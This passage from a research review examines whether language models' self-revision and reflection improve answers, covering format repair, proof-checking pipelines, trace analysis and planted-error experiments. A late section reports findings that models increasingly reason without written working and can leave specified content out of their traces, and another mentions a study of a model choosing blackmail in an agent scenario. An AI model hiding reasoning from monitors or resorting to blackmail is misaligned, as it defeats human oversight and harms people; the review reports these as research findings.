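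*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) reports the strongest contrary result at matched budgets. Five larger open models made three, six or nine attempts, either in parallel or in a sequence where each attempt built on the earlier ones. Sequential attempts did better in 43 of 45 comparisons. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-235B scored 76.7 percent with six attempts in sequence and 30.0 percent with six in parallel.

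The length limit probably accounts for much of that gap. Each attempt could use at most 4,096 tokens, which is short for a competition problem. A parallel attempt that reached the limit was lost, but a model working in sequence could continue its unfinished reasoning in the next attempt. With parallel attempts, the 235B model did no better on the AIME problems than the 30B model of the same family in five of six comparisons, as one would expect if the limit held both back.

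Sharma and Chopra's figures are also inconsistent. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2024 with six sequential attempts, one table gives 66.7 percent, but another gives no more than 56.7 percent, which is the same as the parallel score. Even so, the result suggests that a second pass can beat fresh attempts when a problem needs more reasoning than one attempt allows. Several short attempts can then all fail for the same reason, and continuing one of them may be a better use of tokens.

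### Format repair

A second pass can also raise a score without changing the answer. The scoring program has to find the final answer in the model's text, and it marks the answer wrong if it can't. The text may stop at the token limit, or the model may ignore the requested format. If the model then restates the same answer in the right form, the scorer records a correction. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, call this format repair and separate it from other changes:

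change in accuracy = content change + format recovery − format loss

Each term is a share of all questions. Content change is the share where revision corrects a wrong answer minus the share where it spoils a right one, counting only questions where both answers are readable. Format recovery is the share where an unreadable first answer becomes readable and right. Format loss is the share where a readable right answer becomes unreadable. Qwen3.5-9B appeared to gain 14.5 points on MMLU from revision, but 13.8 of those points came from format recovery and only 0.7 from content change.

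The sum is exact, but it doesn't show that format recovery fixed only the format, since the model might have corrected its reasoning at the same time. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the text of both passes and made the model add a final answer to each, allowing only tokens that formed a valid answer, such as the letters of the options. This made every answer readable, so any remaining gain had to come from something other than format recovery.

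The table shows the six combinations of model and test in which at least 8 percent of first answers had been unreadable.

| Qwen3.5 model and test | First answers unreadable | Apparent gain (points) | Gain with readable answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, MMLU | 19.8% | +14.5 | +5.3 |
| 4B, MMLU | 18.8% | +10.5 | +4.8 |
| 2B, MMLU | 22.7% | +8.0 | −0.3 |
| 4B, CommonsenseQA | 15.0% | +7.0 | +2.5 |
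| 4B, TruthfulQA | 10.5% | +3.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.8B, MMLU | 14.3% | +2.0 | −1.7 |

Forcing readable answers removed 55 to 85 percent of the gap between the apparent gain and the content change, with a median of 71 percent. (Chen and colleagues count eight combinations, but two fall below the 8 percent threshold.) The remaining gains of about five points on MMLU may be real, because some first passes ran out of tokens and a second pass can both finish the reasoning and state the answer. Forcing an answer also adds a small generation step, which could also have affected the result.

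Format effects can also make revision look harmful. Under earlier prompts that encouraged long revisions, Qwen3.5-4B lost 6.8 points on GSM8K, and format effects accounted for 6.5 of them. After the researchers shortened the revisions and raised the token limits, it gained 1.0 point. With a published prompt that instructs a model to keep its answer if it is confident, Qwen3.5-9B lost 1.3 points even though its content change was slightly positive. The prompt required the final answer between pairs of hash signs, which Qwen also uses for headings.

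Some content changes were real, and Qwen3.5-4B gained 3.0 points from them on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. The two smallest models changed readable answers much more often than the larger ones, usually for the worse. A rougher check on two very large models, Hy3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, found apparent gains of 8 to 27.5 points but a content change of exactly zero in all five tests. However, 22 to 49 percent of the first answers were unreadable, and the researchers didn't run the forced-answer test on these models.

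The published totals from most earlier studies aren't enough for this kind of reanalysis. Llama-3.1-8B's large gain on GSM8K in Zhang's data is an obvious candidate for the same check.

### Checking and revising proofs

The strongest evidence for prompted revision comes from mathematical proofs. Huang and Yang (2025) tested it on the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. Their system uses one model throughout, with no web search, code or other tools.

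The model first writes a proof, then reviews and improves it. In a separate call, a new prompt tells the model to act as an examiner and check every step without repairing anything. The examiner lists the faults as either critical errors, which break the argument, or justification gaps, where a claim may be true but lacks a sufficient argument. An optional call removes unfounded complaints from the list. The model then uses the list to revise the proof, and the examiner checks it again.

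The system accepts a proof only if it passes five separate checks, and discards it if serious faults persist. The researchers ran the whole procedure several times per problem when necessary.

The system solved five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. MathArena, a group that evaluates models on new competitions, had tested the same models by having each one write 32 solutions and choose the most promising for human graders. Gemini scored 31.6 percent, Grok 21.4 percent and GPT-5 38.1 percent. These scores must reflect partial credit or several runs, since none is a possible share of six problems. They are therefore not exactly comparable with the system's five out of six, but the difference is still very large.

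Early runs with Gemini included hints for two problems, such as a suggestion to use induction. Huang and Yang later solved both without hints, using more compute. All three models failed on the sixth problem, where repeated checking did not produce the missing idea.

MathArena also ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 competition for university students. The system scored 94.5 percent, which would have placed it third among 434 contestants. Gemini alone scored 57.7 percent. This is stronger evidence than the olympiad result because an outside group ran the test and the competition took place after the code's release.

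These results don't compare the methods at equal token use. Huang and Yang give no token counts, and a procedure with several rounds of revision, five final checks and repeated restarts could easily use more tokens than generating 32 solutions.

### Why proofs favour revision

Majority voting doesn't work for proofs, because two correct proofs of the same theorem may have hardly a line in common. Someone with 32 proofs has to choose one by judging them, and in Mirzaei's experiments judging samples worked less well than voting on them. Revision therefore has a weaker baseline to beat on proofs than on problems with numerical answers, where voting is possible.

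Length matters here, as it did for competition answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was limited to 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, and Huang and Yang saw it use nearly all of them on the first draft. They describe the self-improvement step as giving the model another allowance of tokens to continue its work. Writing 32 separate drafts uses far more tokens in total, but each proof is still limited to the tokens of a single call.

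The repeated checks are also much stricter than a single critique. If the examiner misses a particular flaw 30 percent of the time, and its misses are independent, a proof with that flaw passes all five checks only 0.24 percent of the time. A correct proof that passes each check 90 percent of the time passes all five 59 percent of the time. Rejecting the rest is acceptable because the system can start again.

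If the model can't recognise a certain kind of flaw at all, five checks are no better than one. Huang and Yang report that the examiner seldom missed critical errors, but they base this on observation, not measured error rates. Self-Refine has no such filter, and its feedback step approved nearly every mathematics solution.

The competitive programming system in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) has a similar design, because majority voting is also hard to apply to programs. Its model writes many candidate programs, judges each one several times independently, and revises them using those verdicts. When two versions score equally, the system keeps the earlier one, because a revision based on a wrong verdict can break a correct program. This model had special training in verification, unlike the models Huang and Yang used.

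The models also differ. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 are reasoning models and far stronger than a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, so they may be better at checking answers. The available results can't separate this from the effects of the task, the extra length and the filter. To isolate the effect of revision, a researcher could keep the same model and five checks, but write new proofs with the tokens now used to repair rejected ones.

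## What reasoning traces show about spontaneous reflection

Spontaneous reflection has no marked start in a reasoning trace, unlike the checks in Huang and Yang's proof system, which each begin with a separate call. Researchers who want to know whether spontaneous reflection helps first have to find it in the trace, and their results depend heavily on how they look for it.

### Finding reflection in a trace

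The simplest method is a keyword search. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) counted only "Wait" and "But" as signs of reflection in English traces. Such a search misses cases where a model redoes a sum without comment, and it counts a "but" that only introduces a contrast. It also works only if models use words in their ordinary sense. The Chinese news article *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026) reports that Bronson Schoen of the safety organisation Apollo Research read frontier models' traces and found that words such as "illusions", "craft" and "marinade" became far more common during training. Schoen estimates that these words had something like their English meaning only about a third of the time. A model that uses words this way could reconsider a step without using any word on a researcher's list.

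Another method is to have a language model read the trace and label each passage. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, split traces at phrases like "Hold on" and "Alternatively". Llama 4 Maverick then labelled each passage as progress or review, with five passages on either side for context, and agreed with human labels 90 percent of the time. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, used seventeen categories. Agreement with human labels was good overall but lower for several rare kinds of reflection. The researchers produced the human labels themselves by correcting ones a model had already filled in, which tends to raise agreement. A labelling model can recognise a check that contains no keyword, but its label describes how a passage reads, not whether the passage changed the answer.

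Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured answer changes directly. They had a language model record every line in each trace that gave a candidate answer, and a program checked each candidate against the answer key. *The First Impression Problem* used a cruder rule, which looks for the earliest passage containing the final answer. This rule skips any different answer that came earlier, so it can't detect corrections.

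In the egg problem, a model might write 77, then "Wait", then 87. A keyword search, a judge and an extractor would all find this reflection, and the extractor would also show that the reflection corrected an error. But if the model corrects its mistake right after writing that 4 × 24 is 86, before subtracting the broken eggs, the keyword search and the judge would still find the reflection, while the extractor would record only one answer, 87, so the trace would count as right on the first try.

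### What happens after the first answer

Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. They defined reflection as the text between one candidate answer and the next. In over 90 percent of these passages, the model ended with the answer it already had, or with another correct version of it. Mostly under 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate took up 16.8 to 47.8 percent of the tokens, depending on the model, and the final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 points more accurate than the first candidates. (The average token counts in the paper's detailed results imply a slightly lower range, about 15 to 41 percent.)

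The 2 percent figure makes correction look rarer than it is, because models repeat their right answers many times. Suppose each of 100 traces contains a first answer and four later ones, which makes 400 passages of reflection, and 80 of the traces start with the right answer. If the model corrects 10 of the 20 wrong first answers, its recovery rate is 50 percent, but only 10 of the 400 passages, or 2.5 percent, are corrections.

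The gain also varies widely between the problem sets. AMC is an easier competition than AIME, and Olympiad Bench contains olympiad-level problems. The table shows the accuracy of the first candidate and of the final answer.

| Problem set | Problems × traces | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Change across all eight models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 × 32 | 81.7% → 82.1% | 89.6% → 90.0% | −1.2 to +2.1 |
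| AIME 2025 | 30 × 32 | 67.9% → 70.8% | 85.8% → 86.2% | +0.4 to +2.9 |
| AMC | 83 × 4 | 91.6% → 92.8% | 96.4% → 95.8% | −2.1 to +2.8 |
| Olympiad Bench | 675 × 1 | 72.7% → 80.3% | 78.4% → 82.6% | +3.4 to +8.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 × 1 | 92.2% → 97.4% | 95.2% → 98.4% | +2.6 to +5.6 |

When accuracy is already high, a gain of three points can remove a large share of the remaining errors. On MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1-0528's error rate fell by two thirds, from 4.8 to 1.6 percent. The pooled counts of reflection types are weak evidence about such cases, since 56 percent of the traces come from the 60 AIME problems, where the gains were small.

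Mistakes by the extractor could distort these figures in either direction. The extractor can add a false correction by mistaking an intermediate value for an answer, or miss a real one by overlooking an early wrong answer. When people checked 426 extracted candidates from 100 traces, they accepted 94 percent, but they saw only those candidates, so their check could not reveal answers the extractor had missed.

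### Stopping at the first answer

Kang and colleagues also tested what happens when a model can't reflect on its answer. They trained a small model to spot candidate answers sentence by sentence while Qwen3-8B was reasoning, and stopped the reasoning at the first one. This saved 29.9 percent of the tokens and lowered average accuracy from 84.7 to 80.9 percent. In a second version, another small model read the question and predicted whether reflection was likely to correct an error. If so, the reasoning continued to the third candidate. This version saved 24.5 percent of the tokens and lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points.

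Stopping at the first candidate lost 3.8 points, close to the 3.5 points that Qwen3-8B had gained after its first candidate. The losses and gains don't match on the individual problem sets, though, so the overall similarity is weaker confirmation than it appears.

| Problem set | Gain after the first candidate (points) | Loss from stopping there (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.4 | 4.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
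| AMC | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Olympiad Bench | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| MATH-500 | 5.2 | 3.0 |

The format of the answers may explain the last two rows. AIME answers are always whole numbers, but answers in Olympiad Bench and MATH-500 can be formulas or sets of several solutions. The trace analysis would count a first candidate as wrong if it had an unusual form or lacked one solution. A model made to stop there still writes out a final answer and can put it in the proper form, so stopping lowers accuracy less than the analysis suggests. On the competition sets, where stopping lowered accuracy more, the detector may sometimes have flagged a guess as an answer and cut off reasoning the model still needed.

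Shortening the traces saved a quarter of the tokens but raised Qwen3-8B's error rate from 15.3 to 18.2 percent, which is nearly a fifth more errors. The right choice depends on how much errors matter. Four shortened traces use about as many tokens as three full ones, so they might still be better for someone who takes a vote among several attempts.

### Training on traces with more reflection

Models learn a lot from long, reflective traces, which is odd if reflection rarely corrects an answer. To study this, Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on traces with different amounts of reflection. They took correct traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times and cut each one at its first candidate answer, its second, and so on up to its sixth. The model that had produced the trace then wrote a final answer from that point. Each training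 set contained 28 million tokens, so the set with six candidates per trace, whose traces were longer, covered 3,405 problems, compared with 6,754 for the set with one.

Training on six candidate answers per trace instead of one raised accuracy by 4.05 points, averaged over the two models, when the traces came from Qwen3-8B. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later reflection for 0.3. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, better first answers accounted for 2.65 points and later reflection for a larger share than before, 1.15 points. Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated checks expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem.

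This experiment gave the models few corrections to imitate, because a trace that states the right answer more than six times consists mostly of confirmations. The researchers therefore ran another experiment with about 6,000 problems. Each problem had one trace that contained a correction and one in which every candidate answer was right, and the researchers varied the share of corrective traces from 0 to 100 percent. The chance that a right candidate came directly after a wrong one stayed between 5.0 and 5.9 percent for Llama and between 3.6 and 4.6 percent for Qwen, with no upward trend. Similarly, reinforcement learning improved the first answers of two other models by 7.7 and 4.6 points, but increased the gain from later reflection by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

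All these comparisons credit the first answer with any reflection that came before it. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote an average of 11,823 tokens before its first candidate answer and 3,558 after it. If it noticed a mistake or gave up a bad approach in those first 11,823 tokens, the benefit counted toward the first answer. A change of approach of the kind that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro counted would often not show up in these figures. Better first answers after training could therefore result from better reflection beforehand. The trained models took about as many tokens to reach a first answer whichever training set they had used, which is evidence against this explanation. But a model can check more of its work without writing more, and Kang and colleagues did not count the checks that came before the first answer.

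### Checking without diagnosing

Chen and colleagues studied what models do when they reflect by analysing 277,534 steps, mostly from DeepSeek-R1's solutions to mathematics problems. Most of the reflection was monitoring, in which the model checks earlier work for errors. The model much more rarely worked out why an attempt had failed or changed its strategy as a result. In one of the rare cases, it found that a shape with an area of 288 could not fit inside a triangle with an area of 81. It traced the error to the triangle's coordinates, which it had taken from code meant only to draw the figure, and started again. In many other traces, the model started over without identifying what had gone wrong.

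Checks after the first answer corrected few mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers this way, all by fixing the format. QwQ, another open reasoning model, corrected none and made three right answers wrong. The five format fixes add to the suspicion that format explains part of the gain in Kang and colleagues' figures, although the two teams used different versions of DeepSeek-R1.

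The researchers then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each trace after the first wrong answer and added examples and instructions to find the cause of the error, consider alternatives and adjust the strategy. The models corrected 43 of the 62 answers, or 69 percent.

This is prompted revision, and it shows that the models could fix many of the errors. It is less clear how much the richer instructions contributed. The researchers had picked cases the models had already failed once, so a fresh attempt from the same point would probably have solved some of them too. The sample also contained only wrong answers, so the experiment can't measure how often revision makes a correct answer wrong.

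Chen and colleagues later applied their categories to a newer model, MiniMax-M2. Its correct traces contained a larger share of monitoring than its incorrect ones, which was not the case for the earlier models. It still rarely worked out the causes of its errors.

### Reflection as a sign of trouble

If harder questions lead to both more reflection and more wrong answers, as Yan and colleagues noted, reflection can be more common in wrong traces even if it helps. Whether models reflect more on hard problems depends on how reflection is measured. Kang and colleagues concluded that models reflect more on easy problems, because traces on MATH-500 usually contained more candidate answers than traces on AIME. Qwen3-8B, for example, averaged 6.9 candidates on MATH-500 and 3.7 on AIME 2025. But all eight models wrote more tokens after their first answer on AIME than on MATH-500.

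Feng and colleagues controlled for question difficulty by comparing only traces for the same question. They gave ten reasoning models 300 competition problems in mathematics and 198 graduate-level science questions, and collected 16 traces for each. In most models, shorter traces and those with a smaller share of review were more often right. This pattern was clearest on hard mathematics problems. On easy ones, some of the DeepSeek models did better when they reviewed more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also an exception in mathematics, where more review went with higher accuracy.

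Even two attempts at the same question can differ in how much there is to review, because one may have taken a wrong turn early on. Feng and colleagues found that the share of steps in abandoned lines of reasoning is a better predictor of errors. To measure this share, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet draw each trace as a diagram and mark the failed branches. A larger share went with lower accuracy in all ten models, in both mathematics and science. When the researchers picked the attempt with the smallest share from 64 at each AIME 2025 problem, accuracy was about 5 to 13 points higher than with a random pick. Picking a trace doesn't change what is in it, so this result confirms only that the measure predicts accuracy, although the researchers describe it as causal evidence.

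Their other experiment did change the traces. They took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-oss-120B, cut each one off at the end of a failed branch, and had the model continue from there eight times. They repeated this with the branch removed, and again with a short summary in its place. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer.

| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarised |
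|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed branch still influences the model after the model abandons it. This is plausible, since the abandoned text stays in the model's input. But some of the improvement would occur even if the branches did no harm, because all these traces had ended in a wrong answer and going back to an earlier point gives the model another chance to avoid the error. Tyen and colleagues controlled for this kind of effect by restarting from random steps, and a similar comparison would help here.

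### Steps that don't affect the answer

A passage can also look like a check and have no influence on the final answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the influence of single steps. They stopped the trace after a step, made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability it gave to the answer it had reached with the full trace. Then they made small random changes to the numbers in that step and measured the probability again. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The score for a step is

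score = ½ × (|change in probability, earlier steps intact| + |change in probability, earlier steps altered|)

Suppose altering a step lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.97 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.30 to 0.10 when they are altered. The step's score is the average of the two drops, (0.01 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.105. Zhao and colleagues call steps with very low scores "decorative". On MATH, nearly 60 percent of the steps by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35 percent of those by the much larger Kimi-K2.6. Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. When the researchers deleted the lower-scoring half of the steps and had the model answer from the rest, accuracy stayed largely the same.

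A low score doesn't prove that a check was pointless, because confirming a right answer doesn't change it. Measuring with altered earlier steps partly allows for this, since a correct check could then fix the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the model ignored a correct check and used the altered numbers. But random changes can turn a step into nonsense, which a model may be right to ignore. And if several steps repeat the same result, each can get a low score even though the model needs one of them. Zhao and colleagues describe the score as approximate and say it may miss some causal paths.

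### Newer models on picture puzzles

*AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) studied reflection in eleven recent models on 400 rebus puzzles, in which the shape, position or sound of written characters encodes a phrase. It compared the first and last answers within each trace. Six of the models are shown here.

| Model | First answer right | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Last answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
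| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.5% | 11.9% | 0.0% | 15.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.6% | 6.5% | 5.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.2% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 42.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 50.0% | 22.8% | 5.9% | 58.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 52.5% | 11.8% | 5.3% | 55.3% |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro | 85.6% | 15.8% | 1.8% | 86.4% |

Accuracy rose from first to final answers in all eleven models, by 0.6 to 11.4 points, but most wrong first answers stayed wrong. Depending on the model, the later reasoning made no use of 7.7 to 60.2 percent of the improvements that came up during reflection, such as a better answer or a newly noticed clue.

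These rates cover only traces in which the researchers could identify both a first and a last answer. For some models, these traces aren't representative. Doubao got 86.4 percent of the puzzles with such traces right, but only 41.2 percent of all 400. The recorded reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 105 characters per puzzle, about one sentence, so the researchers probably saw very little of how it reached its answers.

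### Reasoning that researchers can't read

Leading developers mostly withhold their models' raw traces. Feng and colleagues could include only two proprietary models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 mini, and Chen and colleagues chose open models because they needed unaltered traces. Schoen could read frontier models' reasoning only because Apollo Research works closely with companies such as OpenAI. Most published evidence on spontaneous reflection therefore comes from open models, and the strongest models may behave differently.

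A complete trace may not contain all of a model's reasoning either. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests frontier models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how several properties that help people monitor what models are doing are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

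Models can now solve harder problems without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes to solve. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep doing this over tens of thousands of words.

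A model that can do so much unwritten work may also be able to consider an answer, reject it and find a better one before writing anything. A researcher reading the trace would see only the second answer and count it as a correct first try.

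## Planting errors in a reasoning trace

A finished trace contains only the mistakes the model happened to make, and those come mostly from problems it finds hard. Researchers can study other mistakes by planting them in the trace. Suppose a model working on the egg problem has correctly written that 4 × 24 is 96. A program stops it there, changes the 96 to 86 and lets it continue. The model receives the altered text as if it were its own, with no request to check it. If it answers 87, it has recovered from the planted error, and if it answers 77, it has followed it.

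Planting errors lets researchers make causal claims that they couldn't make from reading traces alone. They choose which traces contain the error, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the wrong answers, and continuing the same trace without the error shows what the model would otherwise have answered. They also know where the error is, so they can recognise corrections that the model makes without mentioning them.

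A drawback of planting errors is that the model would usually not have made them itself. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar mismatch by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns into the reasoning of a model acting as an agent in a scenario where it could resort to blackmail. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces barely changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The inserted sentences from outside the trace often fitted badly, and the models ignored them or soon overrode them. A model may ignore a planted error for the same reason.

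### One wrong step in a short solution

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in the solutions of seven models. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then changed one detail, such as a number, an operator or a phrase, and the original model finished the solution as one continuous response. The table shows accuracy in percent. Only QwQ and R1 are reasoning models.

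| Model | GSM8K, unaltered | GSM8K, planted error | MATH-500, unaltered | MATH-500, planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

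The three smallest models mostly followed the error, while R1 lost only 7 points on GSM8K and 2 on MATH-500. The two large models without reasoning training fell in between, though they came fairly close to QwQ on MATH-500. Silver and colleagues conclude that reasoning training strengthens an ability that ordinary models already have. Results were similar on GSM-Symbolic, a set of GSM8K problems with the details changed.

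The models corrected some errors explicitly and others without comment. After a planted claim that overtime pays 1.5 times the normal rate, Llama 3.3 wrote that the problem gives 1.2 and recalculated. In a problem about ice cream, a planted line put 20 servings in a carton instead of 15, and Nemo divided by 15 in the next step without mentioning the 20. Both errors contradict a number in the question, so the model could avoid them by rereading the question, without checking any reasoning. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that errors like these may be too easy.

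Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, counted silent and explicit recoveries separately in experiments run mostly with Gemma 2 9B. They took solutions that had reached the right answer and altered one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. On GSM8K, the model recovered silently in 94.5 percent of cases, corrected the error explicitly in 1.6 percent and ended with a wrong answer in 3.9 percent. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks, it ended with a wrong answer in 40.9 percent.

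The split between silent and explicit recoveries is less certain than the share of wrong answers. A language model labelled the recoveries, and its labels depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. Two human annotators judged many of the corrections it had labelled explicit to be silent, so reflection probably accounts for even fewer recoveries than the model's labels indicate.

The two studies got almost opposite results on GSM8K. Gemma 2 27B answered 12 percent of problems correctly after Silver and colleagues planted errors, while a smaller model from the same family answered 96 percent correctly after Jia and Mu did. The most likely explanation is how they made the changes. Silver and colleagues asked for changes that would lead to a wrong answer if followed, and the example they gave the model that planted the errors also updated the result of the altered calculation. Jia and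 Mu changed a single number or operator. If this turned "4 × 24 = 96" into "7 × 24 = 96", the model could still use the correct result. A recovery rate is therefore not very informative unless the planted error changes what follows.

### Seven kinds of disruption in long traces

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, ran a much larger test on nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all the models had solved. They cut each model's own trace 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the way through, made one of seven changes, and had the model continue eight times. A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

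Most models were close to perfect under every kind of change. The smallest did worst, and changes early in the trace did more damage than later ones. When the researchers inserted one wrong step 30 percent of the way through the logic traces, the eight larger models scored 94 to 99.8 percent, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 63 percent. When they inserted five wrong steps, separated by paragraphs of the model's own reasoning, the larger models scored 85 to 99 percent and the smallest scored 46 percent.

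Recovery depended mainly on the model that continued the trace. QwQ-32B was robust on 97 percent of problems when it took over traces from the smallest model, while the smallest model was robust on only 67 percent when it took over traces from QwQ.

These figures probably overstate how well models recover from real mistakes. A problem that a model with 1.5 billion parameters can solve is easy for one with 32 billion. Some of the planted errors may also have been correct steps. A language model wrote them, and the one the paper gives as an example is correct. The problem says that putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a result 12 less than nine times the number, and the supposedly wrong step restates this. On the other hand, the smallest model may have solved some problems by luck the first time. If so, it would have failed some of them on a second try even without a planted error.

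Recovery also took extra tokens. The table shows how much the trace length changed, excluding the inserted text. The medians are calculated from the paper's results for the nine models.

| Change to the trace | Median change in length | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Correct next step from another model | +6% | 0 to +404% |
| Whole trace so far reworded | −37% | −62 to +331% |
| Random characters mixed into the last step | +18% | +6 to +502% |
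| Last step replaced by a Wikipedia passage | +158% | +53 to +665% |
| Wrong next step | +16% | +9 to +390% |
| Invented mathematical fact | +20% | +11 to +392% |
| Start of reasoning on an unrelated topic | +35% | +21 to +441% |

Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times as much even after a correct step, so restarting the trace probably caused most of its increase. For the other eight models, a wrong step added 9 to 32 percent to the length of the output. Irrelevant text lengthened the output far more than a mathematical mistake did.

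The models often reacted to a change by expressing doubt. After a passage about slavery and the American Civil War, one model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and that it should refocus. In undisturbed traces, 15.3 percent of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. This share jumped after most of the changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. The share was slightly higher in traces that went on to reach the right answer.

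Rewording had the opposite effect. The researchers had another language model rewrite the trace up to the cut while keeping its content. Only 6.8 percent of the sentences in the reworded text expressed doubt, and the reasoning model continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 7.6 percent of its sentences. The traces became shorter in seven of the nine models. Rewording also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, although it was meant to introduce no errors.

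Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is central to recovery. The results fit this conclusion, but rewording the traces changed more than the amount of doubt. It replaced the whole trace instead of one step, and a check found that 7 to 8 percent of the reworded mathematics and logic traces were not fully equivalent to the originals. An unfamiliar style may itself make recovery harder. Silver and colleagues found that QwQ's accuracy on GSM8K with a planted error was 66.4 percent when it continued its own solution and 24.0 percent when it continued one by Llama 3.1 405B. R1's accuracy hardly changed.

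### Longer wrong turns

Recovery looks much worse when researchers insert a whole line of thought instead of one step. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, put four kinds of unhelpful text at the start of a model's reasoning:

- *Uninformative* text rambled about solving the problem without mentioning anything specific to it.
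- *Irrelevant* text solved an entirely different question.
- *Misdirecting* text solved a slightly altered question, such as finding p(6) for a polynomial of degree 3 when the real question asked for p(8) and degree 5.
- *Incorrect* text tackled the right question but reached a wrong answer.

The main tests used five models distilled from R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 2,064 questions in mathematics, science and programming. The researchers first showed the models each text and asked whether it was helpful. The larger models recognised irrelevant text almost perfectly and did well on the uninformative and misdirecting kinds. They were poor at recognising incorrect text, and were much better at solving the same questions from scratch than at judging a wrong solution to them.

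The researchers then had the models continue from the same texts. Without inserted text, all five models answered more than 70 percent of questions correctly. Every kind of inserted text lowered accuracy, and in the worst case a model lost 92 percent of its original accuracy. Being able to recognise irrelevant text evidently didn't ensure that a model would abandon it.

Part of this gap comes from the questions the researchers asked. For irrelevant text, they asked whether it solved the given question or a different one, which told the model what fault to look for. A model in the middle of its own reasoning gets no such hint. Tests of locating errors also tell the model to check, so good results on them don't mean that it will check unasked. Reasoning models have improved a lot on these tests. On the dataset that Tyen and colleagues built, von Recum and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 located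 the first wrong step 84 percent of the time on average across the five tasks, compared with 40 percent for GPT-4.

When Yang and colleagues inserted only the first tenth of an irrelevant text, the smallest R1 model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Smaller models also tended to recover better in two other model families. The researchers read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures and found that it continued with the irrelevant topic in 28. In 29 of the 30, it rechecked its work at least once, but it checked details of the irrelevant problem and never identified that it was solving the wrong one. Of 30 successes, the model identified the mix-up in its reasoning in 16, worked through the real question in its final response in 9, and made a lucky guess in 5.

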